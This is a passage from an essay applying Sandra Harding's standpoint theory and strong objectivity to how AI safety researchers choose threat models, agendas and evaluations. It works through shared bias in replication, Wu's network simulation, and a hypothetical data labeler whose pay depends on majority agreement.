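# Strong objectivity as a method for choosing AI safety research questions

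## What strong objectivity asks, and where AI safety research chooses its questions

Strong objectivity is a standard for research that the American philosopher Sandra Harding (1935–2025) developed in the early 1990s. It requires researchers to take their questions from the lives of people who are burdened by an institution and have little say in it, and to study themselves as critically as they study their subject. Harding, who had biology and the social sciences in mind, argued that this makes research more objective. Few authors have applied her standard by name to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from capable AI systems, although its researchers also have to choose their questions before they can test anything.

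Two concerns about AI models show how much that decision can matter. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, paused work on a forthcoming model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The concern behind such a pause is, roughly, how much a model could help an expert attacker. In an invented example, a woman's partner set up her phone, pays for the AI assistant on it and knows all her passwords. She would ask whose instructions the assistant follows when his conflict with hers, and whether he can read what she types. Her partner doesn't need an expert's hacking tools because he already has her passwords, so a model that failed at every hacking task could still be dangerous to her.

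### Harding and the origins of standpoint theory

Harding came to philosophy after twelve years in New York as a legal researcher, editor and fifth-grade math teacher, and earned her doctorate in 1973, according to UCLA's obituary, *Sandra G. Harding*. Strong objectivity grew out of her work on standpoint theory, a family of views about how social position affects what people can know. *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) traces that family back to Hegel, who argued that the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's position than from the master's. Marx, Engels and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács similarly thought that industrial workers were better placed than owners to understand a class society. In the 1970s, several feminist thinkers independently asked what would follow from applying the same reasoning to women.

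The sociologist Dorothy Smith started from housework and care. She observed that women do the work men do not want to do for themselves, above all looking after bodies and the places where bodies live. This frees men in ruling groups for abstract work, and the better women do their part, the less it looks like work. The political philosopher Nancy Hartsock stressed that living under such arrangements is not enough to see them clearly; people have to work out an understanding together, through political struggle.

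The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins added the figure of the "outsider within". *Learning from the Outsider Within* (Collins, 1986) describes Black domestic workers who raised white families' children and saw at close range that their employers owed their status largely to racism and not to talent, but who could never belong to those families. Collins also retells an episode from the fieldwork of the sociologist Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months. One day Rollins's employers talked in the kitchen as if she weren't there. She wrote field notes in front of them for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing.

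### The two demands

Harding's first demand is to "start thought from marginalized lives", meaning from what people at the bottom of a social order do and undergo every day, as they themselves understand it. Her reason is that people's activities limit what they can understand. Someone who never does the cleaning has little occasion to ask who does it, or why. Smith's starting point leads to those questions, and from there to what the division of labor does to the economy, the state and the family. *The myth of pure science*, a later essay Harding wrote for general readers, gives an example from engineering. Car designers eventually made the driver's seat adjustable so that small drivers could see out of the front window and reach the pedals at the same time. A designer who pictures every driver as a man of average height has no reason to ask whether the driver can do both.

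Noticing a problem of this kind is not enough to give someone a standpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* borrows an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot, in which a person who walks up to a building sees the entrance, while a person in a wheelchair sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. The second person has a different perspective just because of their position. A standpoint is a critical understanding of the social order, which people develop by starting from a position within it. In the example, that would mean finding out with others why architects keep designing such buildings, who approves them and who saves money by it. Harding called a standpoint an achievement, which no one can have just by claiming it.

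Harding's second demand is that researchers be put on "the same critical, causal plane" as whatever they study. A sociologist who wants to know why a group of voters believes something will look at their incomes, schooling and sources of news. Harding would have the same sociologist ask how these factors shaped sociologists' own beliefs, including the true ones. She called this strong reflexivity. It requires studying the whole research community and the society that funds it, so a paragraph of personal disclosure is not enough. It also depends on the first demand, because she thought the most critical study of a scientific community has to start from the lives of people whom that community has pushed aside.

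Harding argued that this applies to the natural sciences as well as to sociology, because scientists always approach an electron or a tree through inherited concepts and earlier debates, which have social causes even if the tree does not. One might still doubt it for physics or computer science, whose objects hold no opinions about themselves. Her argument is disputable for electrons but easier to accept for AI models, which companies build for customers, train on human writing and test against goals that somebody chose.

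### Weak objectivity and the choice of problems

Under the usual standard, which Harding called weak objectivity or objectivism, researchers should keep values out of their work. She thought that in practice researchers who follow it identify only the values on which they differ and miss those that nearly all of them share. She also thought the standard was too broad in principle, because it rules out all values, even though some, such as a commitment to democracy, have in her judgment led to less distorted results.

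Philosophers of science divide research into two stages. In the context of discovery, people pick a problem, define the main concepts and form hypotheses. In the context of justification, they test those hypotheses. On the conventional view, rules of method apply only to the testing, and hypotheses can come from luck, taste or biography. A laboratory can therefore run flawless tests on a badly chosen question without breaking any rule of method. Harding wanted standards that also cover the context of discovery.

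Harding also considered a milder proposal than her own, which was to keep defining objectivity as neutral results and add "start from marginalized lives" to the list of good procedures. She rejected it because she did not believe that any results could be neutral, since later generations will always find the assumptions of an age in its science. She also found it odd to expect researchers who start with social commitments to produce findings free of them. A research team that still believes in neutral results can take its questions from marginalized lives and see whether the research improves, though it will have less reason to look into the social causes of what it gets right.

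### Three misreadings

Harding complained that critics kept misreading standpoint theory, and her essay corrects three mistakes that would be especially damaging in applied work. One is that marginalized people already hold the answers. She wrote that their lives provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas—not the solutions". The explanation often lies in the beliefs and activities of the people who make policy. The woman with the shared passwords can ask whose instructions the assistant follows, but someone would have to examine account permissions, the model's training and the decisions of a product team she has never met to answer her.

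Another mistake is to treat the right starting point as a guarantee of objectivity. Harding called it necessary for maximizing objectivity but not sufficient, because research that begins in the right place can still go wrong at any later step. In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), the philosopher Alison Wylie argued that standpoint theory must not claim that the oppressed automatically know more or know better, or assume that all women, or all members of any group, share some fixed nature. Wylie doubted that any standpoint theorist had ever held either view, and argued that only further inquiry can settle which features of a person's position matter for a given piece of research. A safety team misunderstands the theory if it hires one person from an affected group and expects insight to follow.

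People who are not marginalized can also do this work. Harding liked to point out that Hegel was not a slave, and Marx, Engels and Lukács did not do the kind of labor their theories started from. She credited John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass with original feminist knowledge. On her account, most scientists belong to dominant groups by birth or through their careers, so a method closed to them would leave most research unchanged. But she expected them to prepare thoroughly by listening closely, learning a marginalized group's history and hopes, taking risks for its causes, and examining how they themselves help keep it at a disadvantage. She also insisted that women be "active directors" of the agendas of movements that concern them, a condition researchers do not meet by imagining another person's life from their desks.

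### Why Harding rejects relativism

Harding denied that the beliefs of every social position are equally good, even if all knowledge comes from some social position. She accepted what she called sociological relativism, the fact that different people believe different things, but rejected judgmental relativism, the claim that nobody can rank those beliefs, as "anathema to any scientific project". For example, feminist researchers contradicted earlier theorists who held that only Man the Hunter made important contributions to distinctively human history, and that children who reported sexual abuse were describing fantasies. Both sides cannot be right. Harding held that every starting point limits what people can learn from it, and that some limit it much more than others.

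The philosophers Helen Longino and Susan Hekman raised a problem here that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the bias paradox. If there is no neutral place from which to judge, it is unclear by what standard one starting point is better than another. Wylie proposes judging the resulting claims by their fit with the evidence, internal coherence, consistency with what is well established, and explanatory power, which scientists of all kinds already value. In archaeology, Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson found that researchers who paid attention to gender brought in new evidence from netting, basketry and skeletal remains, and reopened hypotheses that the field had considered settled. On this view, the advantage of a starting point has to be established case by case. This is a weaker claim than that of Harding, who thought the starting point necessary, but a research group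 can check it.

### Where safety researchers choose their questions

Applying strong objectivity to AI safety extends Harding's argument. AI safety research deals mainly with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend; misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm; and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. AI ethics is the study of harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions for which no one is accountable. The woman's case belongs to both fields, because her partner misuses a capable system to watch her. Whether a safety team studies the case may depend on whether someone first labels it AI safety or AI ethics.

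Safety researchers choose questions at three main points. One is when they write a threat model, a structured account of who or what could cause harm, by what path, to whom, and what might stop it. A team that defines the threat as a skilled attacker outside the network has already excluded people who have a password.

AI safety researchers also choose questions when they rank problems. A research agenda is a ranked or grouped list of questions that a field, funder or laboratory thinks worth working on, and it directs money and people toward work on some harms and away from work on others.

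The third point is the design of evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed evaluation that many teams can reuse. Whoever designs an evaluation decides what the system has to do and what counts as failure.

All three appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Within these categories, it uses evaluations to decide whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level. A separate part of the card covers threat modeling. The evaluations belong to the context of justification, while the list of categories belongs to the context of discovery, so making a hacking test more rigorous will not show whether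 the list is missing a category.

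## Why assumptions that everyone shares survive ordinary checks

Scientists guard against one another's biases mainly by repeating one another's work. Harding's case for strong objectivity depends on her view that this can remove biases that differ between scientists but not biases they all share.

### Harding's argument

If a second team repeats an experiment on the same object of study and gets different results, the cause probably lies with the experimenters, and someone can look for it. Harding accepted this, writing that conventional method makes scientists "relatively good" at removing the values on which they differ.

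Replication can expose the influence of a belief only if some teams don't hold it. If every team shares the belief, it affects all their results in the same way, and they take their agreement as confirmation. Harding added that scientific method does not require researchers to seek out observers whose social beliefs differ from their own, and that a community may even keep such people out. She imagined a scientific community that excludes all African Americans and women of all races, in a society with no powerful critiques of racism and sexism. All the members benefit from racism and sexism, whether or not they mean to, and she found it implausible that they would identify racist and sexist values in one another's papers.

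Harding thought that shared beliefs affect every stage of research, including the decision about when to stop. They are hardest to catch when they enter in the context of discovery, where the rules of method do not apply. She concluded that researchers need a deliberate way to start from outside their community's assumptions, and in *Strong objectivity* (1995) she described her program as "a kind of logic of discovery".

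Many feminist biologists and social scientists blamed sexist results on their colleagues' carelessness, a view Harding called spontaneous feminist empiricism. She agreed that carelessness was part of the problem, but she did not think more care would be enough, since a careful researcher can apply a shared assumption consistently.

Her argument understates what ordinary methods can do. She accepted that research sometimes overturns a belief that nearly everyone holds, but attributed this to luck rather than method. Yet scientists calibrate instruments against objects whose properties they already know, and measure the same quantity by unrelated techniques. Both practices can expose an error that all of them share. But calibration requires a case in which the right answer is known, and a second technique is little help if it relies on the same definition as the first.

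### A worked example

A small model makes the argument more exact. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that several teams estimate what percentage of a phone app's users come to harm through it, and that each team's result has three parts:

result = true rate + shared bias + the team's own error

Each team's own error includes chance and any values peculiar to that team, and these errors average out to zero over many teams. The true rate of harm is 12%. The shared bias is minus 5 points, because all the teams count complaints to the company and five in every hundred users are harmed but never complain. Some of these users may live with the person who is harming them and reading their email.

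Subtracting one team's result from another's cancels both the true rate and the shared bias, leaving only the difference between the two teams' own errors. Comparing teams can therefore expose a sloppy team, but not the shared bias. Averaging doesn't help either, because the bias remains in the average, which settles at 7%. If a team's own error is typically about 2 points, four teams will produce a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 9%, and a hundred teams will narrow it to about 6.6% to 7.4%. Both intervals miss the true rate, and adding teams only increases confidence in the wrong estimate.

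Now an outside team interviews users instead of counting complaints, and gets 11%. The gap of 4 points is about twice the typical error of a single team, so it might still be a fluke, and the first thing to do is repeat the interviews. If they keep giving 11%, the two methods really do conflict. The results still do not show which is right, because they fix only the difference between the two biases:

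| True rate | Bias of the complaint counts | Bias of the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −5 points | −1 point |
| 11% | −4 points | none |
| 9% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 7% | none | +4 points |

Every row predicts the same results, so the totals cannot show which is right. The company might favor the last one and argue that the interviewers encouraged people to blame the app for quarrels it had nothing to do with. To choose between the rows, someone has to find the users who reported harm in an interview but never complained, and check what happened to them and whether the app played a part. Without the interviews, nobody would have had a reason to look for those users. A new starting point gives researchers a question to investigate, but it doesn't settle what they will find.

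### Hunters, gatherers and primates

Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, describes a real case that resembles the complaint counts. Theories of human evolution long rested on the assumptions that the demands of hunting had made us human and that men did the hunting. Ethnographers who began to study women in foraging societies found that the women supplied as much as 70% of the group's food in subtropical, desert and temperate regions. The women also traveled widely, knew the regional ecology especially well, and helped decide where the group went next.

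These ethnographers also noticed that when a man caught a small animal, observers recorded it as hunting, but when a woman caught one, they recorded it as gathering. Any number of observers who followed this convention would have agreed that men were the hunters, and more fieldwork of the same kind would have strengthened the agreement. The assumption was part of the definition of hunting, so it took someone interested in what women did all day to notice it.

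The first replacement was the "woman the gatherer" model, in which the skills women needed for foraging had driven human evolution. Within a decade, feminist critics found it as problematic as the model it was meant to displace. Similarly, in primatology, earlier accounts had described female primates as passive and dependent on aggressive males. Field researchers who recorded the females' activities showed that this was wrong, but some of the new accounts made the female sound like an ambitious executive in a modern corporation. The anthropologist Susan Sperling considered such accounts no improvement over the earlier ones.

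By Wylie's account, the criticism eventually led researchers to think that early humans and their ancestors probably lived in groups unlike any observed in recent times, although in 2012 she described the debate as ongoing. Both cases are good evidence that a shared assumption can survive a great deal of competent research, and that people who start from women's activities can find it. Outsiders also brought in assumptions of their own in both cases, as in the lower rows of the table.

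### Why marginalized people and not just any outsiders

This is the weakest step in the argument. In the worked example, any team with a different bias would have revealed the conflict. A rival app maker isn't marginalized, but it has good reason to look for harms that the complaint counts miss. Harding needs a further reason to start with the people an institution burdens.

Her answer is that researchers receive a disproportionate share of the benefits of the social order they are trying to explain, and if they never examine that position critically, they are unlikely to ask the most critical questions about accepted beliefs. Women's lives are a better starting point for questions about a society that tolerates bad conditions for women, because women live under those conditions. More generally, people harmed by an institution have less reason to accept its account of itself. Cardiff University's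 *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists related reasons that philosophers have given: oppressed people tend to have more informative experiences of oppression, stronger incentives to learn about it and criticize it, and contact with others who know about it.

The direction of the shared bias makes the answer more convincing. In the example, the company gains from a low harm rate, and the users missing from the count are among those it harms. Statisticians from another country would also be outsiders, but they might well count complaints like everyone else. If an institution tends to overlook the harm it does to others, it is sensible to look first at the people it harms.

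Still, people can believe something they have less reason to believe. As Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade*, some marginalized people seem genuinely to accept the ideologies that oppress them. Someone who bears a burden may also have a motive to overstate it, which would put the truth nearer the bottom of the table. Marginalized people do not all share one view, either. Harding thought no woman's life was the ideal starting point, and she expected research to start from many lives that partly conflict.

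Wylie defends a narrower claim, using Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam* as an example. Blanche, a Black domestic worker, fills in for a rich white family's usual help and solves a murder. She overhears conversations and empties the trash, so she gets evidence that few others have, and she checks it with a network of people who have worked in similar houses. Her living depends on reading her employers correctly, and she has no stake in their view of themselves. These advantages make her the better investigator for this puzzle, and Wylie's argument doesn't require her to be better at everything.

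By the same reasoning, oppressed people's knowledge also has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan's observation that oppressed people are often kept from education, and so from the means of building theories. A worker in a Mexican export factory may know in detail how managers get more work out of people, but not why international capital brought the factory there or may soon move it elsewhere. On Wylie's version, a research group has to ask, for each project, who can see what others have left out. Users harmed by the phone app may have no advantage on a question about its encryption.

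Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim that marginalization gives people an epistemic advantage. The strong version holds that, with money, training and other resources equal, marginalization makes people better inquirers across a whole domain, such as development studies. The weak version holds only that it lets them see some things that others would miss. Jeong considers the weak version trivial, since a statistics degree also lets people see things that others would miss.

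The weak version may be enough for choosing research questions, because a group that wants to know what it has overlooked does not need someone who is better at inquiry in general. But Jeong argues that anyone who falls back on the weak version has given up a distinct theory and is relying instead on the benefits of diversity.

### Longino's alternative

Longino, one of the philosophers who raised the problem of ranking starting points, agreed with Harding that assumptions shared by a whole community are dangerous. Such assumptions acquire "an invisibility that renders them unavailable for criticism", she wrote in a passage that Jeong quotes. But the remedy in her own theory is to organize criticism among people with different assumptions, without ranking their starting points.

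In *Philosophy of Science*, a survey of feminist work in the field, Rolin describes four conditions that Longino sets for a scientific community. The community must have publicly recognized venues for criticism, respond to that criticism, and share some standards for judging claims. Its members must also have what Longino calls tempered equality of intellectual authority, which means that expertise may affect how much weight a person's view gets, but social or economic power may not. A community's knowledge is more objective the better it meets these conditions.

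In the worked example, a community of this kind would include teams with biases of, say, minus 5, minus 1 and plus 3. They would disagree from the start, so a false consensus at 7% would be less likely to form, and nobody would have to decide in advance whose bias was smallest. Jeong finds two mechanisms in theories like Longino's. Diversity scatters biases that would otherwise point in the same direction, and it gives the group more data and more visible assumptions.

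The history of archaeology offers some support for this view. Research on gender in the field came largely from women, but Wylie reports that nearly half of the people at the first "Archaeology of Gender" conference, in 1989, said they had no affiliation with feminism. Most of the women belonged to the first cohorts of archaeologists that were more than 20% female. Wylie thinks that having so many women in the field upset its assumptions about gender roles and alerted some of them to questions nobody had asked. Many had not worked out a standpoint in Harding's sense, yet they challenged sexist assumptions in nearly every active area of archaeology.

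Rolin reports two main objections to Longino. Some philosophers complain that her account of ideal communities gives little help to scientists who work in flawed ones. Others worry that her account protects the wrong minorities, because racist scientists, if they are few, can demand a hearing in the name of diversity. Harding can answer the second objection because she asks who bears the burdens of an institution, which is different from asking who is outnumbered in a laboratory.

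Longino's conditions are most useful when two starting points have produced conflicting claims, where Harding has less to offer. A research group could well use both approaches, looking to marginalized lives for questions it has missed and relying on organized criticism to judge the answers. It can't include every point of view, so it needs some idea of where to look first, which Longino's conditions don't provide.

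### The bias paradox

The philosopher Louise Antony named the bias paradox. Harding faces it because she holds both that all knowledge is tied to a social position and that some positions distort less than others. Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, reconstructs it in two ways. On the first reading, the two claims contradict each other, because a less distorted view would have to be independent of social position. On the second, some views may be less distorted, but nobody could know which, since every judge also occupies a position.

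The charge of contradiction is fairly easy to answer. In the top row of the table, one method is biased by 5 points and the other by 1, so the second is closer to the truth even though neither is neutral. Engqvist reaches a similar conclusion by separating two kinds of justification. A belief is subjectively justified if it fits with what a person already believes, which depends on their social position. It is objectively justified if that way of forming beliefs also tends to lead to the truth. So everyone's beliefs can depend on their social position while only some of those beliefs are objectively justified.

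His example is adapted from a real case. Two scientists want to know why rhesus monkeys mate more often when the females are ovulating. One, Karl, assumes that the males initiate mating, and spends months trying to find out how they can tell when a female is ovulating. The other, Josephine, has watched scientists overlook women and female animals for years. She considers whether the females might initiate mating, and soon finds that they do.

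It is harder to know which view is less distorted. As the table shows, researchers cannot measure either bias from the results alone. Engqvist aims to show only that standpoint theories are consistent, which does not provide a test for distortion. Rolin describes three attempts to provide one. Longino would leave the matter to a community that meets her four conditions. Another group, which includes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, would test values by their consequences for research. In a controversy, Anderson would prefer the value judgment that leads researchers to a wider range of evidence, including evidence that could count against their own side. A third group agrees about testing but thinks that people often have to organize politically before such evidence can exist, because those with power may obstruct the research or ignore it.

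Anderson's test suits the choice of research questions well. Karl's assumption led to months of fruitless observation, while Josephine's led to something they could both check. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher Rolin discusses, warns that such a test measures how fruitful a value is for research, not whether it is morally right. Bad values sometimes lead to good science. The test also works only in hindsight, so a group choosing its questions now can use it only by looking at how similar past choices turned out.

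### The demand for evidence

Some critics find that record inadequate. Pinnick (1994), in *Feminist Epistemology*, argued that no feminist theory of scientific knowledge had escaped the familiar problems of relativism, and treated Harding's as the best-developed attempt. *Fundamental Epistemology*, an essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels, instead argues that nobody has tested Harding's claim that starting from women's lives makes science more objective. It treats this claim as an empirical hypothesis and dismisses the histories of particular fields that feminists offer as "purely descriptive narratives". It recommends that readers neither accept nor reject the hypothesis until there are data.

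The essay misreads Harding as saying that being a woman is sufficient for the advantage, which she denied, but its demand for evidence is still fair. "Man the hunter" is a well-known case partly because the criticism succeeded. Finding out how often it helps to start from marginalized lives would also require data on the attempts that led nowhere and a comparison with other kinds of outsiders. Evidence that affected people set different research priorities would not be enough, because different priorities can also be worse.

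The same demand applies to the usual practice, however, which nobody has shown to produce better problems than Harding's method would. Wylie concedes much of what the critics ask for by holding that the advantage has to be established case by case, but those comparisons still have to be made.

### Wu's network model

The philosopher Jingyi Wu asked whether an advantage could arise from the way information moves between groups. She built a computer simulation of people learning which of two options is better, and described it in *Epistemic advantage on the margin* (2022) and again in a chapter of her dissertation, *Those Who Know Better* (2023).

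The agents in the simulation are like doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that the old drug works half the time. They don't know whether the new one works slightly more or slightly less often, though in the simulation it is better. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug currently seems better. The doctors then share their results and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

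Suppose that the new drug works either 60% or 40% of the time, and that a doctor is 70% confident that the rate is 60%. One success raises her confidence to 78%. Three failures in a row would instead lower it to about 41%, and she would go back to the old drug. She learns nothing about the new drug from results with the old one, so if all the doctors give up on the new drug after some bad luck, none of them will discover the mistake.

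Wu then divided the doctors into two groups. Members of the marginalized group learned from everyone's results, while members of the dominant group ignored the marginalized group's results. She varied the size of the network from 3 to 18 people and the marginalized share from a sixth to two thirds, and ran each combination of settings 10,000 times. The marginalized group found the better option more often and sooner than the dominant group. Except when the problem was very easy, it also found the better option more often than a community in which everyone listened to everyone.

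That last result is surprising, since the marginalized doctors have no more information than doctors in a community where everyone shares everything. In that community, a run of bad luck discourages everyone at once. Dominant doctors who ignore part of the evidence are slower to give up, so some keep prescribing the new drug, and the marginalized doctors can see from their results that it works. The dominant group and the community as a whole both do worse than they would under full sharing, which is one reason Wu gives for not treating the model as an argument for ignoring people.

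The marginalized group kept some of its advantage when she changed the setup. When people were connected mostly to members of their own group, the marginalized group still found the truth more often, though not always sooner. When the dominant group discounted the marginalized group's evidence without ignoring it, both groups found the truth equally often, but the marginalized group found it first.

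The model shows that an advantage can arise without assuming that marginalized people are wiser or share a fixed nature. It does not show how common the advantage is, and Wu presents it as one possible route among others. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman pointed out that the model does not apply where a marginalized group is shut out of education and so cannot get the dominant group's evidence. Wu notes in the same symposium that industrial scientists who read academic research but keep their own data secret have the same position in the network as the marginalized group. The advantage in her model therefore comes from a one-way flow of information, and it would go to anyone on the receiving end, whether or not they bear an institution's burdens.

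The model also leaves out the problem Harding cared about most. The simulated doctors differ in what they hear, but they all weigh evidence correctly and share no bias. The simulation also fixes their question as a comparison of two drugs, so no doctor can ask why nobody is testing a third.

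## From a marginalized life to a research question

Harding told researchers to start from marginalized lives, but she gave no procedure for turning someone's life into a question a research group can investigate. The six steps below are a reconstruction. Most come from Harding's writings and from institutional ethnography, a research approach that grew out of Dorothy Smith's work on women's everyday lives. The last step is ordinary scientific testing.

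### Institutional ethnography

As a graduate student, Smith learned that a sociologist "should never go out without a concept", as she put it (quoted in Campbell, 2003, *Dorothy Smith and Knowing the World We Live In*). She came to think that such concepts hide the activities they stand for. Institutional ethnographers therefore begin with what people do all day and trace how institutions, often distant ones, organize it.

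Deveau, in *Examining the Institutional Ethnographer’s Toolkit*, gives an example from the Canadian civil service. Deveau sat on a committee that promoted a policy of adapting jobs to disabled employees, then applied for an adaptation and was refused. At first Deveau blamed negative attitudes, but institutional ethnography led Deveau to ask how the department produced such problems. For instance, Deveau has trouble with chairs. The employer and the doctor attributed this to Deveau's body, while Deveau came to see it as a result of organizing office work around sitting. A researcher can follow an application form from one office to the next to see who handles it and by what rules, but can't trace an attitude this way.

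Smith called the starting point of such a study a problematic. *An institutional ethnography inquiry of health care work in special education* defines it as the point where people's actual experience differs from what protocols and policies are meant to do. Researchers then look at texts such as forms and guidelines, through which people who never meet coordinate their work. Kearney, Corman and colleagues (2019), in *Why institutional ethnography?*, describe a study of Canadian nurses whose hospitals tracked admissions, discharges and transfers to control costs. The resulting records were useful to administrators but left out what happened on the wards. Kearney and colleagues also warn that beginners often study only people's everyday experience and never examine the institution.

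The sociologists Marjorie DeVault and Liza McCoy summarize institutional ethnography in a passage quoted in Sicari's textbook chapter. Researchers identify an experience, identify some of the institutional processes that shape it, and investigate how those processes work. The procedure below adds a test of cause and effect. Smith might not have accepted this test, because institutional ethnographers, as Kearney and colleagues describe them, study how things work and reject causal logic. But Harding wanted causal explanations, and a safety team needs them to choose between two ways of training a model.

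### The six steps

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify who bears the system's costs or does its hidden work | A description of the system and of everyone it depends on | A list of groups, with the cost or the work of each | The team lists only customers and its own staff |
| 2. Choose several groups whose interests conflict | The list | A few groups, with a note of what they would disagree about | One spokesperson stands in for everybody |
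| 3. Collect accounts of ordinary days | Time with people, pay for their time, a few guide questions | Detailed descriptions of what people did and in what order | People give opinions about AI, or say what they think the team wants to hear |
| 4. Find what the official account cannot explain | The descriptions, plus contracts, guidelines and published methods | One specific mismatch | The team stops at a complaint, or blames somebody's attitude |
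| 5. Restate the mismatch as a question about the institution or system | The mismatch | A question whose answer could be no | The wording assumes the answer, or asks what is wrong with the people |
| 6. Test it by ordinary methods | The question and a way of measuring the answer | A result, with its uncertainty | The measurement relies on the rule in dispute |

### Whose work and whose costs

A chatbot learns what to refuse partly from people. Workers label data and rank a model's answers, and developers retrain the model on the results, as Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Explaining the ghosts*, count this labor as part of the AI system and recommend drawing maps that include it. Such a map would help with the first step, since a diagram of the software alone may start with "data" and leave out the workers who produced it.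 Rothschild, Wang and colleagues write in *The Problems with Proxies* that those who collect and annotate data have the most intimate knowledge of how it was made, but that critical discussions of it often exclude them.

Ruth, a hypothetical worker in Nairobi, labels a chatbot's answers as safe or harmful and earns ten cents for each label the platform accepts. The system depends on her hidden work, but she has no say in how the platform organizes it.

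The second step is to find people whose interests differ from Ruth's. Some do similar work. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, quotes a man who earned $100 an hour writing reasoning questions for OpenAI and was surprised, because he had read that some contractors got $1 to $2. He has much less reason than Ruth to hurry or to fear a rejection. A team that spoke only to labelers might never consider that Ruth is sometimes wrong, so it could also talk to the reviewers who are responsible for the quality of Ruth's labels, and to women whom a bad answer from the chatbot might put in danger. Stricter checks on labels would help these women but could cost Ruth money.

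### Accounts of ordinary days

The closest existing model for the third step is the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. The researcher Milagros Miceli had the idea by mid-2023 and, in an account published by the project, recalls wanting to avoid harmful research habits seen in academia. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues call the method Workers' Inquiry as a Research Methodology in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. According to LMU's *Qualitative Methods Talk* (2025), the workers act as community researchers who help shape a study's design, interpretation and framing.

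The organizers gave the workers 20 guide questions. *Rethinking the inquiry*, published by the German political foundation FES, reports that one worker found it redundant to ask colleagues about their salaries, since they all earned about the same. In later projects, the organizers presented the list as a starting point and encouraged workers to write their own questions. Academics who sent out a fixed questionnaire would have collected nearly identical salaries and might not have learned that the question was redundant.

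The workers have written about very different lives. The Data Workers' Inquiry lists a report by Roukaya al-Hammada about Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon, and one by Michael Geoffrey Asia about the people behind apparently artificial companions. Workers' accounts can also correct an outsider's guess about what the problem is. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a study that workers helped to produce, found that the African workers it covers objected to exploitative conditions but not to the work itself, and were campaigning for recognition of their profession. Someone who had heard only that data workers look at disturbing material all day might have supposed that they wanted to be rid of the work.

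Outsiders can easily miss the time data workers spend waiting for tasks. A report from CWA, the American communications workers' union, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and on 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. 66% of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours unpaid earns $435 for 37 hours, or a little under $12 an hour. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance.

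A short survey is most useful once researchers know what to count. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a ten-question survey of Kenyan data workers from December 2025, which relates hours, experience, pay, exposure to graphic content and type of employment to one another. The survey can show whether people who see more graphic content earn more, but it is less likely to reveal a condition that none of its questions mentions.

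For the same reason, a researcher will probably learn more by asking Ruth what she did on Tuesday than by asking what she thinks about AI safety. Suppose she opened her laptop at seven and waited forty minutes for a batch. Around ten she reached an answer in Sheng, Nairobi's street slang, that explained how to get a girlfriend drunk without her noticing. A reader who knew only standard Swahili would have taken it for party advice. Ruth saw that it was harmful but marked it safe. The week before, she had marked two similar answers as harmful, and the platform had rejected both labels and paid her nothing for them because most other labelers disagreed.

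### What the official account cannot explain

Companies' public statements about data work are mainly about how contractors treat workers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the news agency AFP that it requires that data labelers be paid at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on fair pay and workplace safety. The parent company of Remotasks, a labeling platform, said that it had closed some accounts for breaking its rules and that workers had been paid for all completed tasks. What that last claim means for Ruth depends largely on whether a rejected label counts as a completed task.

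Published research describes in more detail how requesters check the labels. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of commonsense reasoning about durations, recruited only workers whose past approval rate was above 95% and required them to spend at least five seconds on each task. The researchers collected five human answers per task and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whenever a batch scored below 0.6, they discarded all the answers of the worker with the lowest estimated competence, repeating this until the score reached at least 0.6.

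Other projects screen workers before the labeling begins. For *RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether models notice early signs of danger in videos, workers first labeled 50 videos that experts had already labeled. To stay, they had to agree with the experts on more than 98% of the categorical labels. If each video had one such label, a single disagreement would exclude a worker. Seven annotators went on to do the final work.

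These rules serve a purpose, because some workers do click through tasks at random. But in a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk called one such rule, minimum response times, biased and largely ineffective.

Ruth's label would pass most such checks because she took longer than five seconds, agreed with the majority, and kept a high approval rate. The platform has a record of a competent worker and a safe answer, but nothing in it explains why Ruth marked an answer safe when she recognized it as harmful. The fourth step is meant to find this mismatch. A team that concluded only that "labelers want more money" would have a fair complaint but no question about the model. Deciding that Ruth was dishonest would repeat Deveau's early mistake of explaining a problem by somebody's attitude.

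### A question whose answer could be no

A little arithmetic shows why an honest and careful person might do what Ruth did. Under the platform's rule, her expected pay for a label is:

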